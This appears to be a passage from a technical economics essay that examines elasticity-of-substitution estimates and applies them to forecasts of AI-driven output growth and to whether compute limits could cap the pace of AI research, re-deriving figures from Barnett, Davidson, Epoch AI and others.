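This inference, like those from time series, is vulnerable to confusing substitution with technical change. Countries where investment goods became cheap may also have adopted technologies that needed fewer workers. Gechert and colleagues note that Glover and Short attribute the high estimate to biases, and that automation, offshoring and market concentration can all explain a falling labor share without a σ above one. Oberfield and Raval use local wage differences, which are a more credible source of variation, but their result covers only manufacturing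 and relies on a model of how customers switch between plants.

The estimates differ enough to change forecasts substantially. The table applies each one to the example from the ceiling table, in which labor grows 1,000-fold, capital stays fixed, and capital's baseline income share is 40 percent.

| Estimate | σ between capital and labor | Output after labor grows 1,000-fold (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
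| Gechert and colleagues, best practice | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 2.5–7.1 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, US economy | 0.45–0.87 | 2.1–26 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected mean | 0.9 | 33 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.3 | 190 |

Correcting for publication bias alone cuts the multiple from 33 to 2.5.

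### The elasticity an AI forecast needs

The estimates in the table are most relevant to forecasts that add AI workers to the labor force and predict how much a shortage of machines and buildings would limit output. Even there, the match is imperfect, because historical labor data cover people who could both think and do physical work, while a large increase in AI labor might add only cognitive work. AI also runs on computer chips, which are capital, so AI labor cannot grow 1,000-fold while all capital stays fixed unless the chips become far more productive.

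Forecasts of wages also need the elasticity between AI and human workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that an economy-wide elasticity between capital and labor is uninformative about this kind of substitution in firms or industries, because it combines too many kinds of capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing economies, likewise cautions that plant-level estimates from manufacturing concern traditional capital. For example, the number of conveyor belts a factory buys when wages rise is weak evidence of how many accountants it would replace with software.

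Even for forecasts that treat AI systems as additional workers, the estimates for skilled and unskilled workers, or for natives and immigrants, are imperfect analogies because both concern pairs of human groups with broadly similar abilities. The choice of analogy also largely determines the result. In the nesting example, AI's baseline share of spending on the labor bundle is 5 percent, and AI labor then grows 100-fold. The bundle becomes 1.6 times as large if the elasticity is 1.4, the median uncorrected estimate for skilled and unskilled workers in the 2021 working paper, and 3.4 times as large if it is 4. With the immigration estimates of 13 and 22, it becomes 5.1 and 5.4 times as large. Correcting for publication bias therefore makes a large difference for skilled and unskilled workers but very little for natives and immigrants, who are already close to perfect substitutes.

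For AI research, the relevant elasticity is between computing power and researchers. Using data from four AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it at 2.58 or −0.10, depending on how computing power enters the formula.

All the historical estimates also come from fairly small changes. They measure how firms respond when wages differ between cities or when the number of skilled workers grows over a few decades. Using a constant elasticity means assuming that it stays the same for a 100-fold or 1,000-fold change. AI may also alter how firms respond, by making it possible to automate tasks that no earlier machine could do at any price.

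### Evidence from AI spending and use

Recent studies observe AI use directly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) follows companies that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Stevens works at Ramp, the expense-management company that supplied the data. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending in the data fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

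To connect the two trends, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, and compared how their spending changed afterward. In the most exposed group, AI spending rose by $0.03 for every $1 fall in freelance spending. In the next most exposed group, it rose by $0.30. Stevens thinks the true value most likely lies between these two figures.

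The evidence that AI caused the whole decline is weak. Some firms in the most exposed group had probably hired freelancers for a temporary project and would have cut back anyway. Stevens notes that this group's freelance spending was already unusually high in late 2021. If part of the fall had other causes, firms spent more than $0.03 on AI for each dollar of freelance work it replaced. The data also omit AI purchases from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the cost of engineers who set up the systems.

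Even a perfectly measured ratio of this kind would not be an elasticity of substitution, because it measures only how cheaply AI does the work that shifts to it. The elasticity, σ, depends on how much work shifts when the relative price changes. Suppose two firms each buy 100 tasks from freelancers at $1 a task, and AI can do a task for $0.03. One firm moves 10 tasks to AI, so its freelance spending falls by $10 and its AI spending rises by $0.30. The other moves 90 tasks, so its freelance spending falls by $90 and its AI spending rises by $2.70. Both have a replacement rate of $0.03 per dollar, but the second firm responded far more strongly to the same price.

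The cost saving is also a separate quantity. Stevens describes the $0.03 figure as a 20- to 25-fold saving, although $1 divided by $0.03 is about 33. If AI did all the freelance work in the data equally well at that price, total spending would fall by about 0.64 percent, because freelancers accounted for 0.66 percent of it. This is a useful estimate of the direct gain from replacing freelancers, but it does not show how output would grow if AI became 1,000 times as abundant.

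Katz and Jung, in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* (2026), do estimate elasticities, but not between AI and labor. They used quarterly data from 67 countries and measured AI use by visits to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity. Their nested CES function combines two groups of workers into a labor bundle, which then works with capital. AI enters as a multiplier on each group's productivity,

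effective workers = e^(δ × AI visits) × workers,

where a positive δ means that AI makes the group more productive. This is factor-augmenting technical change. AI has no price or separate quantity in the function that firms could trade off against human labor, so the two elasticities are between the groups of workers and between capital and the labor bundle.

When Katz and Jung divided workers by education, they estimated a positive δ for both groups. The substitution parameter between capital and labor was −0.577 before generative AI and −0.712 afterward, which correspond to elasticities of 0.63 and 0.58. They interpret this change as capital and labor becoming more complementary, but the change is small. The estimate for the period after generative AI implies an elasticity of about 8 between workers with only primary education and those with more, but the substitution parameter is not statistically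 distinguishable from zero, which would make the elasticity one. The unrestricted estimate for the earlier period fell outside the theoretically valid range, so they set the elasticity to infinity.

They estimated these parameters from output alone, without equations for wages or the rental price of capital. In simulations by Leon-Ledesma and colleagues, this approach performed worse than joint estimation. They also did not normalize the function. This is probably a minor problem for their finding that the weight on less-educated workers rose, because they count both groups in millions and the groups have similar average sizes. At those averages, the change in the substitution parameter would by itself alter the ratio of the two weights by only about 3 percent.

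To estimate the elasticity between AI and human labor, researchers would need to know how much work each does, what each unit of work costs, and how firms respond to price changes that are unrelated to other changes in technology. The rapid fall in AI prices should help, but the models have improved at the same time, so the fall in price per word of output understates how much cheaper a completed task has become. Firms may also adopt AI because it can do new tasks rather than because it does old ones for less.

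## Barnett's forecast for automated remote work

Without a direct estimate of the elasticity between AI and human labor, forecasters have to use one from another setting. Matthew Barnett based his mainly on the shift to working from home during the pandemic. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, he estimated how much US output would grow if AI could do all remote work but robots still could not do physical jobs. Remote work here means anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. His estimates ranged from a doubling of output to more than a tenfold increase, and he thought the higher figure more likely.

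### How the forecast works

Barnett first estimated how much work is remote by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classify the job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database. The model labeled 34 percent of the tasks remote. Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs, which pay about 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. In Barnett's data, the top five tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. He suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from home.

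He then combined remote labor R and non-remote labor N in a CES function. AI workers count as extra remote labor and multiply R by 100 to 1,000, which he thinks tens of billions of digital workers could achieve. Half of the people they displace move to non-remote tasks. His pessimistic value of σ is 0.5 and his optimistic value is 10. In normalized form, the function is

Y/Y0 = [0.34(R/R0)^ρ + 0.66(N/N0)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

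If half of the displaced workers move, non-remote labor grows from 66 to 83 percent of the original workforce, so N/N0 is 1.26. The table gives output relative to the baseline, with two intermediate values of σ added.

| σ | R × 100, nobody moves | R × 100, half move | R × 1,000, nobody moves | R × 1,000, half move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
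| 4 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 241 | 241 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 303 | 303 |

A σ well below 10 is enough to produce Barnett's tenfold rise. The rise takes a σ of one if remote labor increases 1,000-fold, and about 1.4 if it increases 100-fold. Above 4, the exact σ matters little, because even perfect substitutes would give a multiple of only 341 with the 1,000-fold increase. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether σ is above one and stays there as remote labor grows.

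### The effect of the baseline

These numbers are easy to compute wrongly because 34 percent is both the amount of remote labor and its share of income. A modeler might enter the inputs as 0.34 and 0.66 in the ordinary CES formula and also set α to 0.34. The results for a 1,000-fold increase, with nobody moving, would then change as follows.

| σ | Normalized function | Ordinary formula, inputs of 0.34 and 0.66 | Remote share of income implied by the ordinary formula |
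|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 34% |
| 10 | 303 | 188 | 22% |

The ordinary CES formula changes remote labor's baseline income share whenever σ changes, which makes the pessimistic forecast too high and the optimistic one too low. Both optimistic figures are enormous, so the error would matter more in the pessimistic case, where it would double predicted output even if no worker changed jobs.

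According to a published critique of the forecast, Barnett's early graphs contained an "initialization error", which he corrected soon after the critic pointed it out. The critic does not explain the error, and it may not have been this one. The critic's summary of the results is mixed evidence. The optimistic figure of 300-fold matches the normalized function. The pessimistic range is 1.5-fold to 3-fold, depending on how many workers move. The normalized function gives 1.5 if nobody moves and only 2.3 if everybody does. The ordinary formula with raw inputs gives 3.0 if everybody moves, which matches the top of the range, though this could be a coincidence.

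### What the pandemic can identify

Barnett argues that if remote and non-remote work were complements, the sudden move to working from home should have caused output to collapse. US GDP fell by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and he attributes much of the drop to people who stopped working altogether.

A calculation shows why this seems to imply a high σ. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* puts the share of US workdays spent at home at 5 percent in 2019 and more than 60 percent at the pandemic's peak. Suppose the share rises from 5 to 60 percent, total workdays stay constant, and a day at home initially pays the same as a day on site. Remote labor then rises to 12 times its baseline, and on-site labor falls to 0.42 times its baseline. Output falls by 56 percent if σ is 0.5, by 23 percent if σ is 4, and by 8 percent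 if σ is 12.9.

Barnett obtained the last value by fitting a CES function to US data from 2008 onward. He warns in a footnote to take it with "a huge grain of salt", because the model is not very robust and covers only one country. He uses it only as a sign that σ is well above one.

Remote-work technology improved at the same time, which complicates the estimate. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, put the elasticity of substitution between working at home and working at the office at about 5, and found that the productivity of working from home rose by about 46 percent during the pandemic. If the calculation above includes that productivity gain, a σ of 4.2 gives the same 8 percent fall in output as a σ of 12.9 does without it. As with the growth data, the change in output alone does not identify σ, because technology can also change,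 even over a few months.

That ambiguity alone has little effect on the forecast. A 1,000-fold increase in remote labor multiplies output by 246 if σ is 4.2 and by 312 if it is 12.9.

The critic adds two reasons to think Barnett's estimate is too high. Government stimulus supported output in 2020, and the fitted function does not account for it. The tasks that moved online were also the easiest to move, so the episode provides little evidence about the work of surgeons, cleaners or firefighters. Barnett himself notes that GDP statistics may not have captured a loss of quality, for example when doctors replaced clinic visits with video calls.

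The most basic problem is that the pandemic changed where people worked much more than what they did. An accountant who takes a laptop home still does accounting. If the amounts of accounting and bricklaying stay the same, output can hold up even if neither can replace the other. The forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot, but the pandemic mostly provides evidence on the elasticity between two work locations.

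The same limit applies to other studies of the period. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen found that output in six rich countries fell by about 13 percent, and calculated that it would have fallen by about 23 percent if firms could have used only workplace labor and capital. They estimate that the elasticity between home and workplace tasks is above one. Their result shows the value of people being able to do their own jobs at home, but a programmer who works from home does not replace a nurse. According to CFO Dive, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared 43 industries and found that those better suited to remote work did not gain or lose more in productivity growth after 2020 than the others. This, too, is what one would expect if location made little difference to the work.

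Barnett anticipates part of this objection. He writes that productivity may have held up because a very large share of tasks could always have been done remotely. He replies that this would hardly matter for his purposes, because AI could then take over a larger share of the economy.

The two interpretations imply large effects of very different sizes. Suppose half of all work, measured by income, can be done remotely and σ is 0.5. Unlimited remote labor then doubles output if no displaced workers change jobs and triples it if half of them do. Without job changes, a tenfold rise would require 90 percent of work to be remote. If σ is 10, the original share of 34 percent is enough for a 303-fold rise.

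### Accountants and bricklayers

Even a correct estimate of σ might not hold for a 1,000-fold increase. The critic illustrates this with an economy of two firms, an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Both use remote and non-remote labor, but the accounting firm uses relatively more remote labor. Customers combine the two products with an elasticity ε, and each firm combines its two kinds of labor with an elasticity σ_firm.

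At the baseline, the aggregate elasticity between remote and non-remote labor is a weighted average of σ_firm and ε, as in Oberfield and Raval's formula for manufacturing plants. ε gets more weight when the firms differ more in their use of remote labor. A high aggregate elasticity can come entirely from customers switching between products, even if neither firm can replace non-remote workers at all.

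The table gives the critic's four versions, with output recomputed for a 1,000-fold increase in remote labor. In each version, accounting initially makes up 34 percent of the value of output.

| Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | ε | σ_firm | Aggregate σ at the baseline | Output (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 306 |
| 99%, 1% | 10 | 0.25 | 9.6 | 228 |
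| 99%, 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 9.6 | 61 |
| 75%, 25% | 44 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The critic gives about 50 for the third version, but solving the model gives 61. The fourth result matches the published one.

In the fourth version, cheap remote labor lowers the price of accounting, and customers quickly switch to it from bricklaying. Non-remote workers move too, because accounting still needs some of them. Once remote labor has grown a little more than fourfold, nearly everyone works in accounting and customers have almost no spending left to switch. The aggregate elasticity then falls toward σ_firm, which is almost zero, so more remote labor adds almost nothing to output. An economist who measured σ before remote labor grew would have found a value of about 10.

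The fourth version's parameters imply an initial remote share of 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25, or 42 percent, although the critic describes all four versions as starting with Barnett's 34 percent. Adjusting the model to restore a share of 34 percent and a σ of 10 raises the final multiple from 2.3 to 2.6, so the conclusion still holds.

The fourth version is a counterexample rather than a realistic forecast. An ε of 44 means that customers would readily substitute very different products, such as a tax return for a brick wall. With an ε of 10, which is still very high, output rises at least 61-fold. More realistic values do not support Barnett's forecast either. The critic cites an influential calibration in which consumers' elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries is 0.9. If ε is 0.9 and σ_firm is lower, the aggregate σ is below one from the start.

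More generally, Baqaee and Farhi show how to derive aggregate elasticities from the behavior of individual producers in a network of firms. The weights in this calculation depend on what firms buy and sell, so they change when the economy changes. The aggregate σ is therefore local, meaning that it describes substitution near the current mix of inputs. The economist Ben Golub raised a related objection to *GATE* (2025), a later growth model from Epoch AI, because it keeps the substitution parameter constant while AI's abilities improve.

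### Letting the elasticity vary

A production function with a variable elasticity is one remedy. In the family that Growiec and Mućk proposed, σ can change by a fixed percentage for each percentage change in the ratio of the inputs. Applied to Barnett's example, with r standing for the ratio of remote to non-remote labor relative to the baseline, this gives

σ = 10r^ψ.

The constant ψ determines how quickly substitution becomes harder. The table shows the effect of a 1,000-fold increase in remote labor for three values of ψ, assuming nobody changes jobs. The three production functions have the same output, income shares and σ at the baseline.

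| ψ | Where σ falls to one | Output after R grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 303 |
| −0.5 | after a 100-fold increase | 172 |
| −1 | after a 10-fold increase | 8.4 |

Choosing among these rows would require observing much larger changes in the mix of remote and non-remote labor than the pandemic produced. A more precise estimate of σ at the baseline would not help.

The choice of function can also determine in advance whether output has a ceiling. In another version by Growiec and Mućk, σ varies with relative income shares and can never cross one, so a forecaster who started σ at 10 would rule out any ceiling. Growiec and Mućk also note that in two-level CES models, the aggregate elasticity between capital and labor can rise steadily, fall steadily, or change direction as capital accumulates.

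Economists have decades of data on capital and labor. Growiec and Mućk rejected a constant σ for the postwar United States and found that σ fluctuated around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined. No comparable record exists for AI and human labor.

### Does output still double?

Barnett's main defense against all these doubts is his pessimistic case, in which he argues that US GDP could still double even if σ is only 0.5. That is slightly too high. At this σ, output in the normalized function reaches 1.90 times its baseline when half of the displaced workers move. A doubling would require either 62 percent of them to move or a σ of 0.53.

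The forecast depends heavily on workers changing jobs. If nobody does, output rises by only 51 percent. Barnett also assumes that a displaced programmer is as productive in physical work as the people who already do it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), displaced workers instead have to search for jobs in other occupations, so some can become unemployed.

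Barnett's estimate is more cautious because he uses 34 percent, which is a share of tasks. The normalized function requires a share of income, which is probably higher because remote jobs tend to pay more. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs that can be done remotely make up 37 percent of all jobs and 46 percent of wages. With their figures, output reaches 2.4 times its baseline if half of the displaced workers move to other work, and 1.85 times if none do.

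The true σ could be lower than Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5. He took that value from research on how easily consumers substitute between food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. The critic traces it to a study of inflation targeting in developing countries, which seems to have assumed its values rather than estimated them. Estimates of how easily US industries can substitute among the materials and services they buy from one another are much closer to zero. If σ is 0.25, output rises by 44 percent when half of the displaced workers move and by 15 percent when none do.

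Barnett considers any σ below one unrealistic because it conflicts with the pandemic data and with the bias-corrected estimate of about 4 for substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. The pandemic data mostly reflect substitution between locations, and the other estimate concerns substitution between two groups of people, so neither rules out a low elasticity between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot.

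He also argues that the CES function leaves out new technology, an important source of growth. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both kinds of labor exactly doubles output. But a larger workforce also produces more new technology, and AI systems that did research could make every other input more productive.

The function also leaves out capital, which works in the opposite direction. Barnett's multiples hold only if the stock of machines, buildings and vehicles grows as fast as output. Suppose capital stays fixed, initially earns 40 percent of income, and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with labor as a whole. The output multiple then falls from 1.9 to 1.4 in the pessimistic case and from 303 to 2.5 in the optimistic case. For output to rise tenfold in the optimistic case, the capital stock would have to quadruple, which would take a decade at about 15 percent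 growth a year.

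## The ceiling on AI research speed when compute is fixed

In forecasts of the speed of AI research, the fixed input is compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Once AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms let a company run more of these systems on the same chips, and they can find still better algorithms. If progress accelerates in this way without more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. But researchers also test their ideas in experiments, which use compute. If compute and research labor are gross complements, fixed compute caps the pace of research, however many AI researchers there are.

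### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argued that complementarity would probably stop such an explosion early. Epoch AI had previously estimated about even odds of an explosion if researchers' effort were the only input, but now thought that condition was most likely false. Among the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and software efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledged that it does not show how strongly compute and researchers complement each other.

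Epoch AI had no direct estimate for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's early estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing. It argued that at this elasticity, an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

The article gives no calculation, but a simple model shows when the claim holds. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labor is proportional to software efficiency S, which starts at one. Compute is fixed and starts with a share of one half. Ideas get harder to find as software improves, which slows progress by a factor of S^(−β). The growth rate of efficiency, relative to its initial rate, is then

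[0.5 + 0.5S^ρ]^(1/ρ) × S^(−β).

If labor were the only input, growth relative to its initial rate would be S^(1 − β), which keeps rising with S when β is below one. With σ at 0.7 and β at 0.3, growth instead peaks after a sevenfold improvement in efficiency, only 21 percent above its initial rate, and then slows. With β at 0.2, the peak comes after a 25-fold improvement, and with β at 0.5 or more, growth never accelerates. Epoch AI's claim therefore holds only if β is at least 0.27 and better software increases only the supply of labor, not the number of experiments.

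### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, restated the argument as a CES function in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and then argued against it. Output is the pace of software progress, and the inputs are cognitive labor and compute. He sets the share parameter at 0.5 and measures both inputs relative to today, so the function is normalized at today's research and the usual ceiling formula applies. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labor raises the pace to 5.7 times today's, which he rounds to 6. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace.

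An elasticity σ of exactly 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0. Davidson had been told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Those values of ρ correspond to σ between 0.45 and 0.87, the range that Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke reported for the US economy. The best-practice estimate of σ = 0.3 from the meta-analysis by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues would lower the ceiling to 1.35.

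These ceilings limit the pace of progress, not how good the software can become. If efficiency normally improves three- to fourfold a year, a pace 5.7 times as fast would improve it between 500- and 2,500-fold a year, as long as ideas did not get harder to find. Davidson counts progress as an explosion only if effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware, which requires an average pace 8 to 10 times the current one. A ceiling of 6 rules this out, while a ceiling of 32 would allow it. He puts the probability of such an explosion at 10 to 40 percent.

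Davidson argues for a ρ closer to zero, first noting that the economic estimates are limited because they come from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize production around the abundant input, and fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work within weeks. In principle, enough of them could work through an experiment's calculations in their heads. He calls this a toy example, and it fails when compute is fixed, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more compute doing the calculations than the experiment would.

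The historical data also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times. That exceeds the 5.7-fold gain that unlimited labor could produce at ρ = −0.4 with equal shares, so either the guess or the function is wrong. At ρ = −0.2, a sixfold gain is possible but requires the equivalent of a 100-fold increase in staff.

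He also argues that AI research can advance by several routes, such as better-designed experiments or extrapolation from small ones, and that compute would have to limit all of them. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds low ceilings implausible. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers estimated that abundant AI labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If these figures are treated as ceilings and the shares are equal, they imply a ρ between −1 and −0.23, which is below his range, although abundant labor is not quite the same as unlimited labor.

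Davidson writes that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table gives the pace of progress relative to today with equal shares, and it shows that the difference matters earlier than that.

| Growth in research labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
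| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 19.9 | 65.6 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

After a 1,000-fold increase in labor, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

### What companies spend

The ceiling is very sensitive to the share parameter, but Davidson treats this parameter as less important than ρ and keeps it at 0.5 throughout. If a company minimizes its costs, compute's share in the normalized function equals compute's share of research spending, which is at least partly observable.

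The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. With those figures, compute's share is 1,000/1,700, or 0.59, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 3.8.

The compute figure is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that the $1 billion was an amortized cost, spread over "multiple years". Assuming a two-year schedule, it estimates that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion. OpenAI also spent $3 billion on what it called training compute. Because nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of research and development compute. It estimates that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

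| Research compute in 2024 | Compute's share | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares assumed | 0.50 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| $1 billion | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14 | 202 |
| $2 billion | 0.74 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 20 |
| $5 billion | 0.88 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Davidson's explosion requires research to move at least 8 times as fast as it does today. With the $2 billion figure, the ceiling is below that even at ρ = −0.2, and with $5 billion it is below that even at ρ = −0.1.

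The labor figure is just as uncertain. AI companies pay their researchers largely in equity, which salaries don't include. If total pay was 2.5 times salaries, compute's share under the $1 billion figure is 0.36, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 rises to 12.5. But some of the salaries may have gone to people outside research, which would lower the ceiling.

Spending shares may also misrepresent what each input contributes. A fast-growing company may be unable to hire and train as many good researchers as it wants, and may buy compute for future use. One commenter on the regression estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. These guesses imply a compute share of only 0.29. The ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is then 22, or 13 if the diminishing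 returns in the guesses also apply to the pace of progress.

Forecasters can't avoid the problem by starting from a plausible ceiling either, because the pace of progress approaches the same ceiling much more slowly when compute's share is higher. Davidson takes this approach, calling any ceiling below 10 implausible and any below 30 somewhat implausible. If the ceiling is 30, a 1,000-fold increase in labor speeds up progress 10-fold when compute's share is 0.5, 7.6-fold when it is 0.59, and only 2.1-fold when it is 0.88.

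### One researcher, or an abacus

Davidson also posted his argument on the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that it would give absurd results if applied in other circumstances. The commenter's first example is a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could assume ρ = −0.4 and equal shares, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. Yet today's companies already progress far more than six times as fast as that researcher could. The second example is a world with today's researchers but only an abacus for compute, where the same reasoning would imply that modern chips could speed up research only sixfold.

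The CES function does not imply either result. Suppose shares are equal today, and cut research labor 10,000-fold, which is roughly the effect of replacing 1,000 researchers with one slow one. The pace relative to today's is then

[0.5 + 0.5 × (1/10,000)^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = 1/1,881.

Compute has not changed, so unlimited labor would still raise the pace of research to 5.7 times today's. Today's pace is 1,881 times the pace with one researcher, so the ceiling is 5.7 × 1,881, or about 10,600, times the one-researcher pace. Normalizing the function in the one-researcher world gives the same answer, provided it uses compute's share in that world. That share is only 2.5 percent, because almost any gain there would have to come from more labor.

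| Starting point, compared with today | Compute's share | Speedup from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| Labor 10,000 times lower | 2.5% | 10,600 |
| Labor 100 times lower | 13.7% | 144 |
| Today | 50% | 5.7 |
| Compute 100 times lower | 86.3% | 1.44 |
| Compute 10,000 times lower | 97.5% | 1.06 |

All five rows describe the same function. The absurd ceilings come from resetting the shares to one half at every starting point, which amounts to using a different function each time.

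Davidson gave a similar reply. He argues that nobody would assume equal shares in a world with only one researcher, where AI companies would pay almost nothing for extra compute, or in a world with only an abacus for compute, where they would pay almost nothing for extra researchers. He defends the assumption for today's companies because they pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. These observations show that both inputs are valuable, but not that they are equally valuable. Compute shares of 0.2 and 0.8 are both consistent with them, but give ceilings of 56 and 1.7 at ρ = −0.4.

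*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a more realistic, less extreme version of the thought experiment. It compares today's AI companies with one that has the same total compute but fewer researchers and less time. The post argues that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge, fast automated workforce to make correspondingly more, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of extra labor ran out just at the level of today's researchers.

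When inputs are complements, however, cutting labor slows progress by more than increasing labor by the same factor speeds it up. At ρ = −0.4 and equal shares, a tenfold cut in labor makes progress 4.1 times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 2.4 times faster. Someone can therefore believe that a slow company would fall far behind and still accept a low ceiling. The thought experiment is still evidence against functions in which a large cut in labor hardly matters, such as those with a compute share of 0.88.

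### A decade of diverging inputs

The past growth of compute relative to labor is a harder problem for low values of ρ. The same commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI research in 2012, while the labor devoted to frontier AI research had grown by only three or four. By these estimates, compute per researcher rose 10,000- to 100,000-fold.

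If shares are equal today and ρ is −0.4, the last row of the table approximates 2012, when unlimited researchers could have sped up progress by at most 6 percent. If shares were instead equal in 2012, compute's share today would be at most 2.5 percent, and unlimited labor could speed up progress more than 10,000-fold. Neither result seems credible, since good researchers were valuable in 2012 and companies compete for compute now. Values of ρ closer to zero are easier to reconcile with the record. At ρ = −0.1, with equal shares today, unlimited labor in 2012 would have made progress 16 to 28 times as fast.

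Low values of ρ also imply that companies should spend a falling share of their research budgets on compute as it becomes cheaper. At ρ = −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher cuts the ratio of compute spending to salaries by a factor of 40. To reach OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries after such a rise, a company would have had to start at about $57 of research compute for every dollar of salaries. Compute budgets have instead grown greatly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals include the compute that serves customers, so they do not measure the research share directly.

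Others replied that compute has also become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the ratio of compute to labor should rise even if the two are complements. This is a fair answer to an argument based only on quantities, but it does not explain the budgets, because spending already reflects prices.

Biased technical change could reconcile a low ρ with these data, as it can with national growth data. If better tools had made each researcher 10,000 times as effective, effective labor would have kept pace with compute and the shares need not have moved. Steeply diminishing returns to compute would have a similar effect. Diminishing returns to labor, for instance from researchers duplicating one another's work, would make a low ρ harder to reconcile with the data.

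Davidson called the historical argument against his simple function "pretty compelling". He concluded that anyone who uses raw compute as the input should set ρ above −0.2.

### Counting experiments instead of compute

He thought the argument had less force if the input was the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. If such an experiment takes 1 percent of the compute of a frontier training run, the number a company can run is

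E = 100 × (total compute / compute of a frontier training run).

A company with ten times the compute used in its frontier run has enough for 1,000 of these experiments. If its total compute and the compute used in its frontier run both grow 100-fold, it still has enough for only 1,000. Davidson guessed that E had fallen slightly over the previous decade, while effective research labor had perhaps grown tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. By these guesses, the two inputs have diverged by about one order of magnitude instead of four or more.

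At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold divergence is unremarkable. If shares were equal at the start of the decade, experiments now have a share of 72 percent, and unlimited labor would speed up progress 2.3-fold. If shares are equal now, unlimited labor would speed up progress 5.7-fold, down from 23-fold at the start of the decade. Counting experiments also explains why compute budgets grow, because a company has to buy more compute just to keep the number of experiments, E, constant as its frontier models grow.

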